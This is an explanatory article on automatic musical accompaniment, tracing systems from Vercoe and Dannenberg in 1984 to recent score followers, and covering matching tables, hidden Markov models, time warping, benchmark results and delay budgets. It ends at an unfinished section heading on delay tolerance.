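# Real-time inference of human intent: what automatic musical accompaniment shows about assistive agents

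## What is automatic accompaniment, and what must it infer about the player?

In automatic accompaniment, a computer program plays the written accompaniment of a piece of music while following a live musician. The musician plays the solo part of a sonata or concerto on an ordinary instrument, and the program keeps adjusting its timing to match. Researchers built the first such programs in the early 1980s, and later ones include practice apps for students and amateurs. The technique is a useful case for designers of assistants because the program has to infer what the musician is about to do while they are still playing, and act before the evidence is conclusive.

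A violinist is playing the slow movement of a concerto while a program plays the orchestra's part through loudspeakers. The melody climbs to a high note, and the orchestra has a chord that should sound at the same instant. Three or four notes before the high note, the violinist starts to slow down. The printed music does not specify by how much, and the violinist may not know in advance either. The program will play the chord too early if it keeps the original speed, and too late if it waits to hear the high note, because a note cannot be identified until some of it has sounded. It therefore has to choose a time for the chord in advance, based on a few slowing notes, and revise that time as it hears each new note.

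### Scores, beats and signals

The score, or printed music, gives the pitch and nominal duration of each note in both parts and shows where the parts should coincide. It measures durations in beats, the regular pulse to which a listener taps a foot. A beat has no fixed length in seconds until the performer chooses a tempo. Musicians usually state tempo in beats per minute, but accompaniment researchers tend to use the beat period, the duration of one beat in seconds. A longer beat period means a slower tempo. At 100 beats per minute, the beat period is 0.6 seconds.

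An onset is the moment a note begins, and the time difference between two onsets that should coincide is their asynchrony. If the violinist slows from 0.6 to 0.75 seconds per beat with two beats left before the high note, an accompanist still at the old tempo plays its chord after 1.2 seconds, but the violinist reaches the note after 1.5, an asynchrony of 0.3 seconds. Cancino-Chacón, Peter and colleagues (2023), in *The ACCompanion*, a paper on an automatic piano accompanist, give 30 to 40 milliseconds as the average asynchrony between two human players, so this one is roughly eight to ten times the average.

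The violinist slows down on purpose. Deliberate departures from strictly regular timing are called expressive timing, and they are much of what a soloist contributes. In *A Bayesian Network for Real-Time Musical Accompaniment*, the applied mathematician Christopher Raphael describes the score as elastic material that each performance stretches in its own way. He writes that the score "simply does not address most interpretive aspects of performance".

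How the program finds the player's note onsets depends on the instrument. A digital piano can send MIDI, a format that reports each note's pitch, time and force directly, so the program doesn't have to analyse sound. But a pianist never strikes all the notes of a chord at exactly the same moment, so the program that Cancino-Chacón and colleagues built treats everything that arrives within a window of 10 milliseconds as one event. With a violin or a flute, the program has to detect each new note by analysing the sound from a microphone. The time between an onset and the program's report of it is the detection latency. In *Music Plus One and Machine Learning*, Raphael (2010) puts it at 30 to 90 milliseconds in most cases, and concludes that a program that only responds to the notes it has detected cannot keep an orchestra together with a soloist.

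### The origin in 1984

Before these programs existed, a player without an accompanist could use a recording. The best-known series, Music Minus One, sells recordings of the accompaniment alone, with a few warning clicks at the start. In Indiana University's *What is Music Plus One?*, Raphael describes playing along with one as a "heartfelt yet futile battle of wills", which the player always loses. Composers of electronic music had the same trouble. Barry Vercoe, who taught composition and computer music at MIT, wrote *Synapse* for viola and a computer-generated tape, and the violist had to listen hard and fit every phrase to the tape. In *Barry Vercoe interviewed by James Gardner* (2012), Vercoe says that such parts put the performer "into a straitjacket".

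Vercoe's answer was the Synthetic Performer. MIT's 2025 obituary, *Professor Emeritus Barry Vercoe, a pioneering force in computer music, dies*, dates it to a fellowship in 1982–83 at IRCAM, the Paris institute for research in music and acoustics. In an interview with Larson and Ethier (2013), in *Music at MIT Oral History Project*, Vercoe said the aim was to give the performer back the freedom to speed up and slow down that chamber musicians have always had with one another.

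For the first version, the flautist Larry Beauregard fitted optical sensors to the 15 keys of a flute, and the computer read them 30 times a second. A given fingering can produce about three different notes, depending on how hard the player blows, so Vercoe planned to add filters that would show which note was sounding. Until the filters worked, the program relied on fingering alone, and it kept getting ahead of the player. At the end of a phrase, a flautist puts the fingers in position for the next note while taking a breath, and the program treated this prepared note as if it had been played. Beauregard thought he could learn to stop doing this, but he couldn't.

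Vercoe presented the system in *The Synthetic Performer in The Context of Live Performance* (1984) at the International Computer Music Conference in Paris that October. Roger Dannenberg, a computer scientist, presented *An On-Line Algorithm for Real-Time Accompaniment* (1984) at the same conference. The two had worked independently, and their papers appear back to back in the proceedings. The hardware soon became ordinary. In *Method and apparatus for providing coordinated accompaniment for a performance*, a patent filed in 1985, Dannenberg (1988) suggests an IBM PC, a commercial pitch-to-MIDI converter, and a Roland synthesizer.

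Dannenberg split the problem into three tasks, and the split has lasted. The program must detect the notes that the player performs, match them to the score in spite of errors, and play the accompaniment in step with the player's progress. For the third task, Dannenberg used a virtual clock, according to Bodo's summary in *Classical papers in Computer Music*. As the patent describes it, the clock counts score time, and the program plays each accompaniment note when the clock reaches that note's place in the score. Each time the program matches the performance to the score, it resets the clock and adjusts the clock's speed. Between matches the clock keeps running, so the program in effect predicts that the tempo will hold.

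The matching task is to estimate the player's place in the score as the music is played. It has become its own field, called score following. *Musical Score Following and Audio Alignment* (Lee, 2022) lists automatic page turning and feedback for students among its other uses.

Raphael's system, Music Plus One, divides the same work slightly differently, into modules called Listen, Predict and Play. Listen does Dannenberg's detecting and matching in a single step, reporting the onset of each solo note already tied to a position in the score. Predict estimates when the coming notes will fall and sets a time for the next orchestra note. Play stretches or compresses a recording of a real orchestra, without changing its pitch, so that it reaches the right note at the set time. Raphael's earlier descriptions had only Listen and Play, with forecasting as part of Play. By 2010 forecasting had its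 own module, which reflects how much of the difficulty turned out to lie in it. In the violinist's case, Predict would give the chord a provisional time as soon as the previous orchestra note had sounded, then recompute that time after each solo note on the way up. The chord would play when the latest estimated time arrived.

The playing task has expanded over the years. Cancino-Chacón and colleagues, restating Dannenberg's list, call it "expressive accompaniment generation", meaning that the accompaniment should respond not only to the player's tempo but also to loudness and articulation (how short or connected the notes are), which a virtual clock does not represent.

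Several groups have built working systems along these lines:

- Music Plus One, which Raphael had been writing for about fifteen years by 2010, follows a soloist through a microphone and plays a recorded orchestra.
- Antescofo, from IRCAM, follows live players in contemporary works and keeps the electronic parts in time with them.
- The ACCompanion, from Johannes Kepler University in Linz, takes MIDI from a pianist and plays the other part, for example on a computer-controlled piano.
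- Yamaha's ensemble system, which Yamaha's *AI Music Ensemble Technology* describes, can add a camera to the microphone, and in 2016 it let members of the Berlin Philharmonic perform with a re-creation of the late pianist Sviatoslav Richter's playing.

### Place, timing and interpretation

All of these programs estimate things about the player that no sensor reports. It helps to keep three of them apart.

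One thing the system must infer is the player's place in the score. This is nearly trivial for a careful performance of a simple tune, but it gets harder when players hit wrong notes, leave notes out, add ornaments or go back a bar. Even good sensor data can point to the wrong place, as the example of Beauregard's fingers shows.

The program must also infer timing, meaning when the next note will come. It can identify the player's place exactly and still play its chord three tenths of a second early. Place concerns the present, or strictly the very recent past because of detection latency, whereas timing concerns the next second or so and has to be inferred from indirect evidence.

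The last is interpretation, meaning how the player wants the passage to go. If a violinist plays one note late, the violinist may have adopted a slower tempo, so that the following notes will be slow too, or may have lengthened that one note for emphasis and will return to the old tempo at once. These call for different responses even though the delay is the same, since an orchestra that mistakes a single lengthened note for a new tempo will drag through the next bar. Raphael therefore gives the two possibilities separate variables, so that the program need not treat every long note as a change of speed.

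A single performance seldom settles such questions, and much of the evidence comes from rehearsal. Raphael reports that generally fewer than ten rehearsals were enough for the system to anticipate a soloist's habits. Vercoe told Gardner about a similar experiment with a violinist playing a piece by Fritz Kreisler, the sort of music in which players vary the tempo freely. The program's first predictions were always wrong, but it recorded where and by how much, and after about four rehearsals it had the performance "pretty much figured out". Vercoe added that this was statistics, and that the program had no model of a phrase or of why a player would linger at the end of one.

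Interpretation also includes how the player wants to be timed relative to the accompaniment. Beauregard had knobs that set how quickly the program should catch up after falling out of step, and whether it should then play exactly with the flute or a little behind. When Vercoe got the filters working and the tracking became accurate, the old settings felt wrong to Beauregard. Vercoe told Larson and Ethier that Beauregard "wanted to be further out in front", although Vercoe had expected a flautist with a reliable partner to be content to play exactly together with it. This is one player, and Vercoe was recalling it almost thirty years later, so it is weak evidence for a general finding. It does suggest that what a person wants from an assistant may depend on how good the assistant is, in which case the preference has to be estimated again whenever the assistant improves.

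Yamaha gives nearly the same list for its own system: which part of the sheet music the person is playing, at what speed, and with what kind of expression. The list is short because the score specifies almost everything else, including the order of the notes, which of them belong to the player, which should sound together, and where the piece ends. Dannenberg, in *Human Computer Music Performance*, observes that accompaniment programs typically contain no representation of music theory, structure or form. He suggests that they have succeeded because all the effort could go into two clear problems, aligning the performance to the score and adjusting the playback to match. The program doesn't have to infer what the player is trying to play, so "intent" here covers only when and how they play it.

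### Who has the right of way

In the study of assistance, an assistive agent is a system that acts for or alongside a person to serve that person's aims. The person whose intentions it should serve is called its principal, and in accompaniment this is the player. The agent overrides the principal when it replaces the choice the principal was making with its own.

A machine can override a player without having any aims of its own. A Music Minus One recording does so in every bar because it cannot respond. A program that does respond can still override the player by being early. Raphael writes that when the accompanist reaches a meeting point first and "steps on" the soloist, the soloist has to struggle to regain control of the performance, "perhaps feeling desperate and irrelevant in the process".

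Overriding the player also corrupts the program's evidence about what the player wants. If the violinist hurries to rejoin an orchestra that has come in early, the program detects faster playing, which looks just as it would if the violinist had wanted to speed up. Raphael noticed a mild form of this problem in rehearsal. Soloists tend to compromise at first, pulling the orchestra only part of the way toward the interpretation they want, so the program learns from the earliest rehearsals an interpretation that nobody intended. Partly for that reason, and partly because musicians keep changing their minds, Raphael trains the system only on the several most recent rehearsals.

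The concerto is a clean case because convention has already settled who decides. In Raphael's phrase, the soloist mostly has the "right of way". If the violin and orchestra don't play the high note together, the orchestra is at fault, even if the violinist slowed down more than good taste would allow. A researcher can therefore treat the asynchrony as the accompanist's error and measure it in milliseconds, without deciding whose version of the passage was better. There is also a practical demand for accompaniment that follows a soloist. The music school at Indiana University, where Raphael did much of this work, had about 200 student pianists in 2010, but its regular orchestras performed two piano concertos a year with student soloists.

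The soloist's priority can even be built into the training procedure. In the earlier version of the system, Raphael first trained the timing model on performances of the accompaniment alone, which gave it what he called a "practice room" interpretation, the way an accompanist plays with nobody to follow. He then trained it further on the soloist's performances. This changed the model substantially where the solo part gave information about the timing and left it largely alone where the soloist was mostly silent, so the accompanist's own interpretation survived only where it did not conflict with the soloist's.

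Always giving way to the soloist works because the soloist has almost total authority. It would be the wrong policy in an opera, where the orchestra is often the singers' equal, or in a lesson with a five-year-old violinist who needs someone to keep the beat.

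## How does the machine find the player's place in the score?

Whether an accompanist follows or leads, it first has to know which note the player has reached. Having the score makes this much easier. Raphael distinguishes recognition, in which a program works out the notes from the sound alone, from alignment, in which the program already has the notes in order and only has to match the sound to them. In 2010 Raphael considered recognition a completely open problem, especially for music with several parts, but alignment already worked well enough for students and teachers to play concertos with the program.

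Score followers work by alignment, and they differ mostly in what they align. Dannenberg's program aligns a list of notes with the score. Raphael's aligns short slices of sound with the score, using a probability model of how each note should sound and how long it should last. Followers based on time warping align the live performance with another recording of the same piece.

### Dannenberg's matching table

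Dannenberg's method works on the list of notes that a pitch detector or a keyboard produces from the performance. In the patent, the program builds a table with a row for each note in the score and a column for each note played so far. Each cell holds a rating. In the simplest version, the rating is the largest number of notes that the program can match, in order, between the score up to that row and the performance up to that column.

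The program adds one column each time the player plays a note. To fill a cell, it takes the larger of two neighbours, the cell above and the cell to the left. If the score note for that row is the same as the note just played, it also looks at the cell diagonally up and to the left, adds one, and keeps the result if it is larger. Cells beyond the edge of the table count as zero. In symbols, with r for the row and c for the column:

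M(r, c) = max[ M(r−1, c), M(r, c−1) ], and, if the notes match, M(r, c) = max[ M(r, c), 1 + M(r−1, c−1) ]

Suppose the melody is C D E F G A and the player leaves out the E. The finished table looks like this:

| Score | plays C | plays D | plays F | plays G | plays A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | **1** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| D | 1 | **2** | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| E | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| F | 1 | 2 | **3** | 3 | 3 |
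| G | 1 | 2 | 3 | **4** | 4 |
| A | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | **5** |

When the player plays C, the top cell becomes 1, and the 1 carries down the column because no other row matches. When the player plays D, the cell in the D row becomes 2, one more than the 1 diagonally above it in the previous column. When the player then plays F, the E row doesn't match, so it stays at 2. The F row matches, so its cell becomes 3, one more than the 2 in the E row of the previous column.

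Dannenberg's program must locate the player during the performance, so it can't use the usual method of waiting until the end and tracing the best alignment backwards through the table. Instead, it stores the largest number reached so far, and whenever a match produces a larger one, it reports that the player is at that row. The bold cells trigger these reports. The F raises the maximum from 2 to 3, so the program reports the new place at once, despite the missing E.

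The detailed procedure in the patent uses a stricter rating, the number of matches minus the number of score notes skipped. With this rating, the F earns one point for matching and loses one for the skipped E, so the rating only ties the earlier maximum of 2 and the program reports nothing. The next note, G, brings the rating to 3, and the program reports that note's place in the score, one note later than before. Until then, the virtual clock keeps the accompaniment moving at the old speed.

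The delay gives some protection against wrong notes. If the player had accidentally hit A instead of E, a program using the simple count would have matched that A to the last note of the melody, raised the count to 3, and placed the player at the end. With the stricter rating, the three skipped notes lower that match's rating to 0, so the program ignores it.

For a long piece the full table would be large, so the program fills in only a window of rows around the player's expected position. This keeps the work per note the same however long the piece is, which mattered on the computers of the time. The centre of the window can move forward by at most two rows for each note played, and it never moves back. Since each column depends only on the one before, the program can also discard older columns.

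The table contains no durations, so a note that arrives far too early matches as well as one that arrives on time. Each note either matches or doesn't, so the table also can't represent uncertainty about what the player played. That is reasonable if the list of notes is reliable, but with a microphone it often isn't, and the matcher can't distinguish the pitch detector's errors from the player's.

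### A chain of hidden states

Raphael's Listen module cuts the sound into frames, about 30 a second, and after each frame it recalculates the probability that the player has reached each point in the score. It does this without ever making a list of notes. It uses a hidden Markov model, a probability model in which an unseen state, here the player's place in the score, moves step by step and produces what the microphone picks up.

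Each solo note has its own short chain of states. The first few represent the attack, which is the burst of sound when a bow or breath starts the note, and the rest represent its sustained body. The last state of one note leads to the first state of the next. Raphael uses variants of the chain for rests, very short notes and notes that may end in silence. A whole piece becomes a network of thousands of states.

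The sustain states also encode how long the note is likely to last. At each frame the process moves on to the next state with probability p or stays where it is with probability q = 1 − p. It therefore spends 1/p frames in each state on average, and a chain of m states lasts m/p frames on average, with a variance of mq/p². The probability that the chain lasts exactly l frames follows what statisticians call a negative binomial distribution, where C(l−1, m−1) is the number of ways to choose m−1 things from l−1:

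P(L = l) = C(l−1, m−1) · p^m · q^(l−m), for l = m, m+1, ...

A one-beat note at 100 beats per minute should last 0.6 seconds, or 18 frames. A single state with p = 1/18 gives the right average, but its standard deviation is about 17 frames, so it hardly helps predict when the note will end. Nine states with p = 1/2 give the same average with a standard deviation of about 4 frames, or 0.14 seconds, so the longer chain predicts the ending more precisely. It also makes the note last at least nine frames, because the process spends at least one frame in each state.

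The distribution has a longer tail on the slow side, which Raphael considers musically reasonable because players often hold a note much longer than written but rarely make it much shorter. If the program has several earlier performances of the piece, Raphael sets m and p to match the average and variance of those performances. Otherwise, he takes the average from the score and chooses a variance large enough to reflect how little information the program has about this player.

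The model also calculates the probability of hearing a given frame in each state, using three measurements. Burstiness, or how abruptly the signal changes, separates attacks from sustained sound. Energy separates notes from rests. The spectrum, which shows how the sound is spread over frequencies, is by far the most useful. A note with frequency f should produce peaks at f, 2f, 3f and so on, and the model compares the measured spectrum with the pattern expected for each note in the score.

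The forward update puts duration and sound together. In *Score Following with Hidden Tempo Using a Switching State-Space Model*, Jiang and Raphael (2020) write it as a product of three factors: the probability that the program had given to the previous state, the probability of the move from that state to the new one, and the probability of the new frame's sound in the new state. The program adds up these products over every route into a state, then rescales the results so that they sum to one:

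new(x) ∝ P(sound | x) · Σ P(x | x′) · old(x′), summed over all previous states x′

Suppose that after one frame the program assigns a probability of 70% to the last state of D and 30% to the next note, E, and that p is 1/2. Before the program processes the next frame, half of the 70% moves on, which leaves 35% on D and 65% on E. That frame's spectrum is four times as probable under E as under D. Multiplying and rescaling gives about 12% for D and 88% for E.

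Dannenberg's table has no equivalent of the 12%. Raphael's program can keep both possibilities open for a few more frames. It reports the onset of E only when the probability that E has begun passes a set threshold.

### When the program hears itself

A microphone in front of a violinist also picks up the orchestra through the loudspeakers. If the orchestra plays a pitch that the soloist is due to play next, the follower may mistake it for the soloist's note and move the accompaniment forward, which produces more sound for it to detect. Raphael describes this as the system "chasing its own shadow". The program could keep going with little help from the soloist.

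Raphael switches the follower off while the soloist is silent. This helps, but it doesn't solve the problem when both are playing, because the soloist and the orchestra tend to share many pitches.

The better remedy uses the fact that the program knows exactly what it is playing. In place of the pattern expected from the solo note alone, pₙ, the model compares each frame with a mixture of that pattern and the spectrum of the orchestra's current sound, qₜ:

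expected spectrum = λ pₙ + (1 − λ) qₜ, with λ between 0 and 1

If the violinist is still holding a D when the orchestra comes in on an equally loud E, the microphone picks up half D and half E. Without the correction, neither "the soloist is on D" nor "the soloist is on E" explains this sound, and the program has no good basis for choosing the right answer. With the correction and λ at 1/2, the program predicts half D and half E if the soloist is still on D, which matches the sound exactly. If the soloist had moved to E, it would predict only E, leaving the D unexplained.

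Raphael was somewhat surprised to find that, in practice, the sound that comes back through the microphone agrees only weakly with the sound the program sends to the loudspeakers. Raphael reports, without giving a measurement, that the correction nearly eliminates the problem when qₜ is estimated with some averaging. A separate MIDI keyboard avoids the problem altogether because it sends only the keys that the player presses.

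### Stretching one recording against another

Time warping finds how to stretch one recording of a piece in time so that it matches another, without needing a list of notes or a probability model of them. If the program knows where each note of the score falls in one of the recordings, it can use the match to find the player's place.

The usual method, dynamic time warping, again fills in a table, but the rows and columns are now frames of sound, and the cells hold costs where Dannenberg's held counts. Let e(t, s) be the difference between frame t of the live performance and frame s of the reference. The cheapest way to match everything up to that point costs:

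K(t, s) = e(t, s) + the smallest of K(t−1, s−1), K(t−1, s) and K(t, s−1)

The alignment is the route through the table with the smallest total mismatch. A diagonal step advances both recordings by one frame. A step in the live performance alone means the player is taking longer over this moment than the reference did, and a step in the reference alone means the player is quicker. The slope of the route is therefore the player's tempo relative to the reference.

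The standard method can't align even the first frames until both recordings are complete. *An On-Line Time Warping Algorithm for Tracking Musical Performances* (Dixon, 2005) adapts it to run while one recording is still arriving. Dixon's program takes a frame every 20 milliseconds and compares only the increase in energy at each frequency, which makes the onsets stand out. It extends the table a row or a column at a time in the direction of the best match so far. If the newest live frame and the newest reference frame match each other best, both recordings advance. If the newest reference frame fits an earlier live frame better, the reference has fallen behind, and only the reference advances. If the newest live frame fits an earlier reference frame better, the program waits for more live sound.

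Two settings limit this. The first is the window, the number of recent frames the program considers, which Dixon set to 500 frames, or 10 seconds. The second is the number of steps Dixon's program may take in a row along one recording before it has to advance the other. The maximum is three, so the player can be up to three times faster or slower than the reference. In the ACCompanion, the window is 2 seconds, and the program can move by at most 0.1 seconds in one step. With a narrow window, the program can lose a player who strays from the reference, but widening the window makes a false match with a similar passage nearby more likely.

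Dixon tested the program on recordings of 22 pianists playing two excerpts by Chopin, aligning all 231 pairs of performances of each excerpt. The average error was 84 milliseconds. A version that could use both complete recordings had an average error of 30 milliseconds, so most of the error came from aligning the music without access to what the pianist played next.

A follower can recover part of that loss by rechecking its earlier decisions. Arzt and Widmer (2010), in *Simple Tempo Models for Real-Time Music Tracking*, describe a "backward-forward strategy" in which the follower repeatedly works backwards from its current position to find the best match between the recent sound and the score. For the last few seconds, this backward match is much more accurate than the one chosen in real time, because it uses the sound from before and after each decision. The follower then uses it to correct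 its estimate of where the player is now.

The machine needs a reference to compare with the live playing. Arzt and Widmer use a software synthesizer to turn the score into a mechanical performance in which the time of every note is known. Cancino-Chacón and colleagues prefer earlier recordings of human performances, ideally by the same player, which another program has already matched to the score. They argue that people tend to play a piece in much the same way each time. A recorded performance also contains the trills and the slowing at the ends of phrases that a score leaves out. The ACCompanion runs several followers at once, each with a different reference, and averages their estimates.

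### How accurate are the followers?

Researchers have mostly tested their followers on small sets of music or compared them only with variants of the same method. *Matchmaker* (Park, Cancino-Chacón and colleagues, 2025) presents an open-source library for comparing the methods on equal terms. The library includes two time-warping followers, one based on Dixon's algorithm and one on Arzt and Widmer's later work, and a hidden Markov follower as a baseline.

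Park and colleagues tested all three followers on recorded solo piano from three collections. (n)ASAP contains technically demanding pieces, and Batik contains Mozart sonatas played by a single pianist. Vienna4x22 has 22 performances of each of four short excerpts, so it tests how a follower handles different interpretations. The researchers fed in each recording frame by frame, as if it were arriving live, and compared the followers' output with the true time of each beat.

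| Collection | Follower | Median error (ms) | Beats within 100 ms | Beats within 2 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (n)ASAP | Time warping (Dixon) | 97 | 58.5% | 89.4% |
| | Time warping (Arzt) | 91 | 58.3% | 92.8% |
| | Hidden Markov | 346 | 22.2% | 43.8% |
| Batik | Time warping (Dixon) | 104 | 51.7% | 89.4% |
| | Time warping (Arzt) | 107 | 53.0% | 89.7% |
| | Hidden Markov | 642 | 10.8% | 61.9% |
| Vienna4x22 | Time warping (Dixon) | 133 | 43.2% | 82.5% |
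| | Time warping (Arzt) | 153 | 44.5% | 86.7% |
| | Hidden Markov | 319 | 33.3% | 75.9% |

The figures for 100 milliseconds are averages over pieces, and those for 2 seconds are shares of all beats. The two time-warping followers are similarly precise, but the Arzt version keeps its place on more beats in all three collections. Park and colleagues attribute this to its backward-forward strategy, which corrects early mistakes, whereas the Dixon version tends to skip over uncertain passages.

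The medians leave out every error of more than two seconds. This makes little difference for time warping, but the hidden Markov follower was within two seconds on only 43.8% of the (n)ASAP beats, so its median error of 346 milliseconds describes only that minority. Its median over all the beats would be more than two seconds.

The results also depend on how error is measured. When Park and colleagues measured it in beats, the hidden Markov follower was within two beats of the right place 76.9% of the time on (n)ASAP, against 85.2% for the Arzt version. The 76.9% is hard to reconcile with the 43.8%, because two beats take less than two seconds in most of these pieces. Park and colleagues warn that small differences in how they calculated the errors sometimes changed the results noticeably. The ranking is the same under both measures, but the size of the gap is uncertain.

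The test conditions make the results better than they would be on stage. Park and colleagues kept only the performances that an offline aligner, which has the whole recording available, could match with an error below 100 milliseconds, and this excluded the hardest cases. They also synthesised each score at close to the average tempo of the performance being followed, which nobody would know in advance at a concert. The test had no room acoustics, and no accompaniment from a loudspeaker that the program could mistake for the player. The number of performances is also unclear, because the paper's table of datasets gives 177 performances of 77 pieces and its text gives 184 of 93.

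The result also doesn't show that hidden Markov models are the wrong approach. The baseline had no tempo model to estimate the beat period and predict the next onset, and Park and colleagues think this may partly explain its poor performance. It tended to get stuck on long notes, as one might expect of a follower that predicts poorly when the next note is due.

Other experiments suggest that tempo is only part of the explanation. Jiang and Raphael added a tempo variable to a follower of this family and tested it on 50 piano excerpts. It was 69.1% accurate, a modest improvement over the 65.0% of an established algorithm. They point out that piano music is also hard to follow because neighbouring chords share notes, the pedal prolongs old chords into new ones, and fast playing blurs everything together.

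The ACCompanion also has a hidden Markov follower, which does track tempo. Cancino-Chacón and colleagues compared it with their time-warping follower on MIDI recordings of pieces by Chopin and the finale of Beethoven's *Waldstein* Sonata. The median error was 645.7 milliseconds for the hidden Markov follower and 60.6 for time warping. The hidden Markov follower placed 5.5% of the notes within 25 milliseconds and missed the rest by more than 100. Time warping placed 86.7% within 100 milliseconds.

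However, this comparison heavily favored the time-warping follower. Cancino-Chacón and colleagues had only one performance of each piece, so they made five references for this follower by copying the test performance and randomly shifting the notes in time, with a standard deviation of 100 milliseconds. Each reference therefore had the same trills and wrong notes as the test performance, and nearly the same expressive timing. The hidden Markov follower had only the score, in which the notes of a trill aren't written out. The test shows how much a nearly perfect reference helps, and a real rehearsal recording would help less. Even with this advantage, the time-warping follower had a mean error of 1.8 seconds on the *Waldstein*.

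The difference between the two methods seems to disappear when a program has the entire recording to work with. Cancino-Chacón and colleagues cite a systematic comparison, by several of the same researchers, that found similar results for time warping and hidden Markov models in offline alignment of classical piano pieces. I don't think the evidence supports ranking the two methods in general, but for live piano the quality of the reference probably matters at least as much as the choice of algorithm.

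### Following a picture of the page

All of these followers need a machine-readable score, which does not exist for much printed music. Some newer followers work from an image of the sheet music instead. Earlier versions located the current line, bar and note separately, so they could place the note outside the bar or the bar outside the line.

Yang, Chen and Han (2026), in *CODA*, make the choices in order. Their program first picks the line of music that the player is on, then a bar within that line, then a position within that bar:

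P(line, bar, note | sound, page) = P(line | sound, page) · P(bar | line, sound, page) · P(note | bar, line, sound, page)

The note then always falls inside the bar. Each choice also narrows the next, so the program doesn't have to search the whole page for a single note.

One neural network summarises all the sound so far, at 20 frames a second, and another processes the page image. The program scores each line of music by how well its appearance fits the sound, keeps the best three, and does the same for the bars within each of those lines. It adds a learned penalty for moving to a different line or bar, which makes it less likely to jump back and forth between passages that look alike. It then picks the combination of line and bar with the highest total score, and finally locates the note.

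A mistake about the line would make everything after it wrong, so Yang and colleagues trained the program in two phases. At first they always gave it the correct line. Later they increasingly used the program's own choice instead, up to 70% of the time, to make training more like real use.

Yang and colleagues tested their system on 94 piano pieces with synthesised sound and on real recordings of 16 piano pieces. On synthesised sound, it placed 91.4% of onsets within a tenth of a second. CYOLO-SB, an earlier program that also tracks lines, bars and notes, placed 83.7%, and a simpler version of that program that tracks only notes placed 84.2%. Removing the step-by-step selection from Yang and colleagues' system lowered its figure to 86.9%, the largest drop from removing any single component.

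On the real recordings, CODA scored 74.3% and CYOLO-SB scored 63.0%. A version of CYOLO-SB trained on additional private data, which CODA did not have, scored 70.6%. These percentages can't be compared directly with Matchmaker's, because the pieces are different and Yang and colleagues count note onsets, while Park and colleagues count beats.

The program still needs someone to supply the position of every line and bar on the page. The page images in both tests were computer-generated, including those paired with the real recordings. Yang and colleagues have not yet tested the program on scanned pages, on other instruments or with a live microphone.

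## How long should the machine wait before acting on what it hears?

A follower usually becomes more certain of a note the longer it listens, but the moment to play along with that note passes while it does. Raphael considers this tradeoff between accuracy and delay one of the main challenges of following a live player. The simplest policy would be to wait until the program has identified the violinist's high note, then play the orchestra's chord at once. The chord would be late by the sum of several delays.

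### The delay budget

Sound takes about 3 milliseconds to travel one metre (Chafe, Cáceres and Gurevich, 2010, *Effect of temporal separation on synchronization in rhythmic performance*). A microphone one metre from the violin therefore adds about 3 milliseconds of delay, and a loudspeaker three metres from the violinist adds about 9 more.

Identifying the note usually takes much longer. Pitch is the rate at which a sound wave repeats, so a program needs some of the wave to measure it. The lowest note on a piano repeats 27.5 times a second, or once every 36 milliseconds, and the next key up repeats 29.1 times a second. Most programs find pitches by computing the spectrum of a short stretch of sound, and the smallest frequency difference they can resolve is roughly one divided by the length of that stretch. With 128 milliseconds of sound, a program can separate frequencies about 8 hertz (repetitions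 per second) apart. It would need about 0.6 seconds to separate the two lowest piano notes, which differ by 1.6 hertz. In practice it can also use the overtones, where the gap between neighbouring notes is wider.

*Exploring System Adaptations For Minimum Latency Real-Time Piano Transcription* (Hu, Peter and colleagues, 2025) measured what is lost when a program waits less. The researchers adapted a neural network that writes down the notes of a piano performance as it is played. Most earlier programs of this kind had delays of 128 to 320 milliseconds, and the researchers wanted 30 or less. The original network analysed 128 milliseconds of sound centred on the moment being transcribed, so it always had to wait for the 64 milliseconds that came after. The researchers shifted and reshaped this stretch of sound so that it ended sooner.

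They scored each version by combining the share of notes it found with the share of its reports that were right, counting a report as right if it was within 30 milliseconds of the true onset. The score was 26% with 10 milliseconds of sound after the onset, 35% with 20, 39% with 30, and 40% with the full 64. So cutting the wait by about half barely lowered the score, but cutting it further, from 30 milliseconds to 10, lowered the score by a third. The scores are low partly because they kept training short for these comparisons. After longer training, their strictest version reached 37%, compared with 67% for the original network, which could use much more of the sound after each onset.

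The designers of the original network reported a delay of 174 milliseconds, but Hu and colleagues noticed that one of its components averages over a whole 10-second block of sound. The network can't answer until the block is complete, so the real delay is 10 seconds.

A score follower's task is easier than this network's because it has the score, but Raphael's program still usually needs the 30 to 90 milliseconds mentioned earlier.

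Computation adds a little more delay. Park and colleagues timed the two steps their followers perform on each frame of sound. The first step reduces the frame to features, the numbers that the follower compares with the score. It took 0.9 milliseconds with a simple measure of energy at each frequency and 43 milliseconds with the constant-Q transform, a more elaborate analysis that spaces its frequencies like the notes of a scale. Since a new frame arrives every 33 milliseconds, a follower using the slower features would fall further behind with each frame unless it worked on several at once. The slower features also gave less accurate alignments than the simple ones. The second step, alignment, took 0.07 milliseconds for the Arzt version of time warping, 1.2 for the Dixon version and 3.6 for the hidden Markov follower.

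These timings exclude hardware delay. Washburn, Wright and colleagues (2021), in *Temporal Coordination in Piano Duet Networked Music Performance (NMP)*, measured this delay in their laboratory, where two digital keyboards controlled a synthesizer on a computer. On average, a note sounded 25 to 35 milliseconds after the player pressed the key.

With these figures, the budget for a program that waits for the violinist's note looks like this:

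| Source of delay | Milliseconds |
|---|---|
| Sound travels from the violin to a microphone 1 m away | 3 |
| The program identifies the note | 30–90 |
| The program computes features and alignment | 1–46 |
| The equipment produces the chord | 25–35 |
| Sound travels from a loudspeaker to the violinist 3 m away | 9 |
| Total | 68–183 |

The total is rough because the figures come from different systems, and Raphael's figure may already include some of the computing time. A MIDI keyboard would remove most of the time needed to identify the note, but the equipment would still take time to produce the accompaniment.

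Even the lower total is about twice the 30 to 40 milliseconds by which two human players are typically out of sync. The comparison also understates the problem, because a program that waits for each note is always late, while a human partner is sometimes early. This is why Raphael calls a purely responsive accompanist "hopeless" for music with a pulse and relies on prediction, which the next section explains.

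Reacting is enough for some other music. Composers such as Penderecki, Xenakis, Boulez, Cage and Stockhausen wrote pieces with little or no regular pulse, and their scores often give durations in seconds instead of beats. These scores can still mark where the soloist and the accompaniment should meet, but listeners have no steady beat that would make a short delay sound like a mistake. According to Raphael, the IRCAM score follower waits for certain events in the solo part and responds to them, and this has worked in a variety of pieces.

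### How much delay can musicians tolerate?

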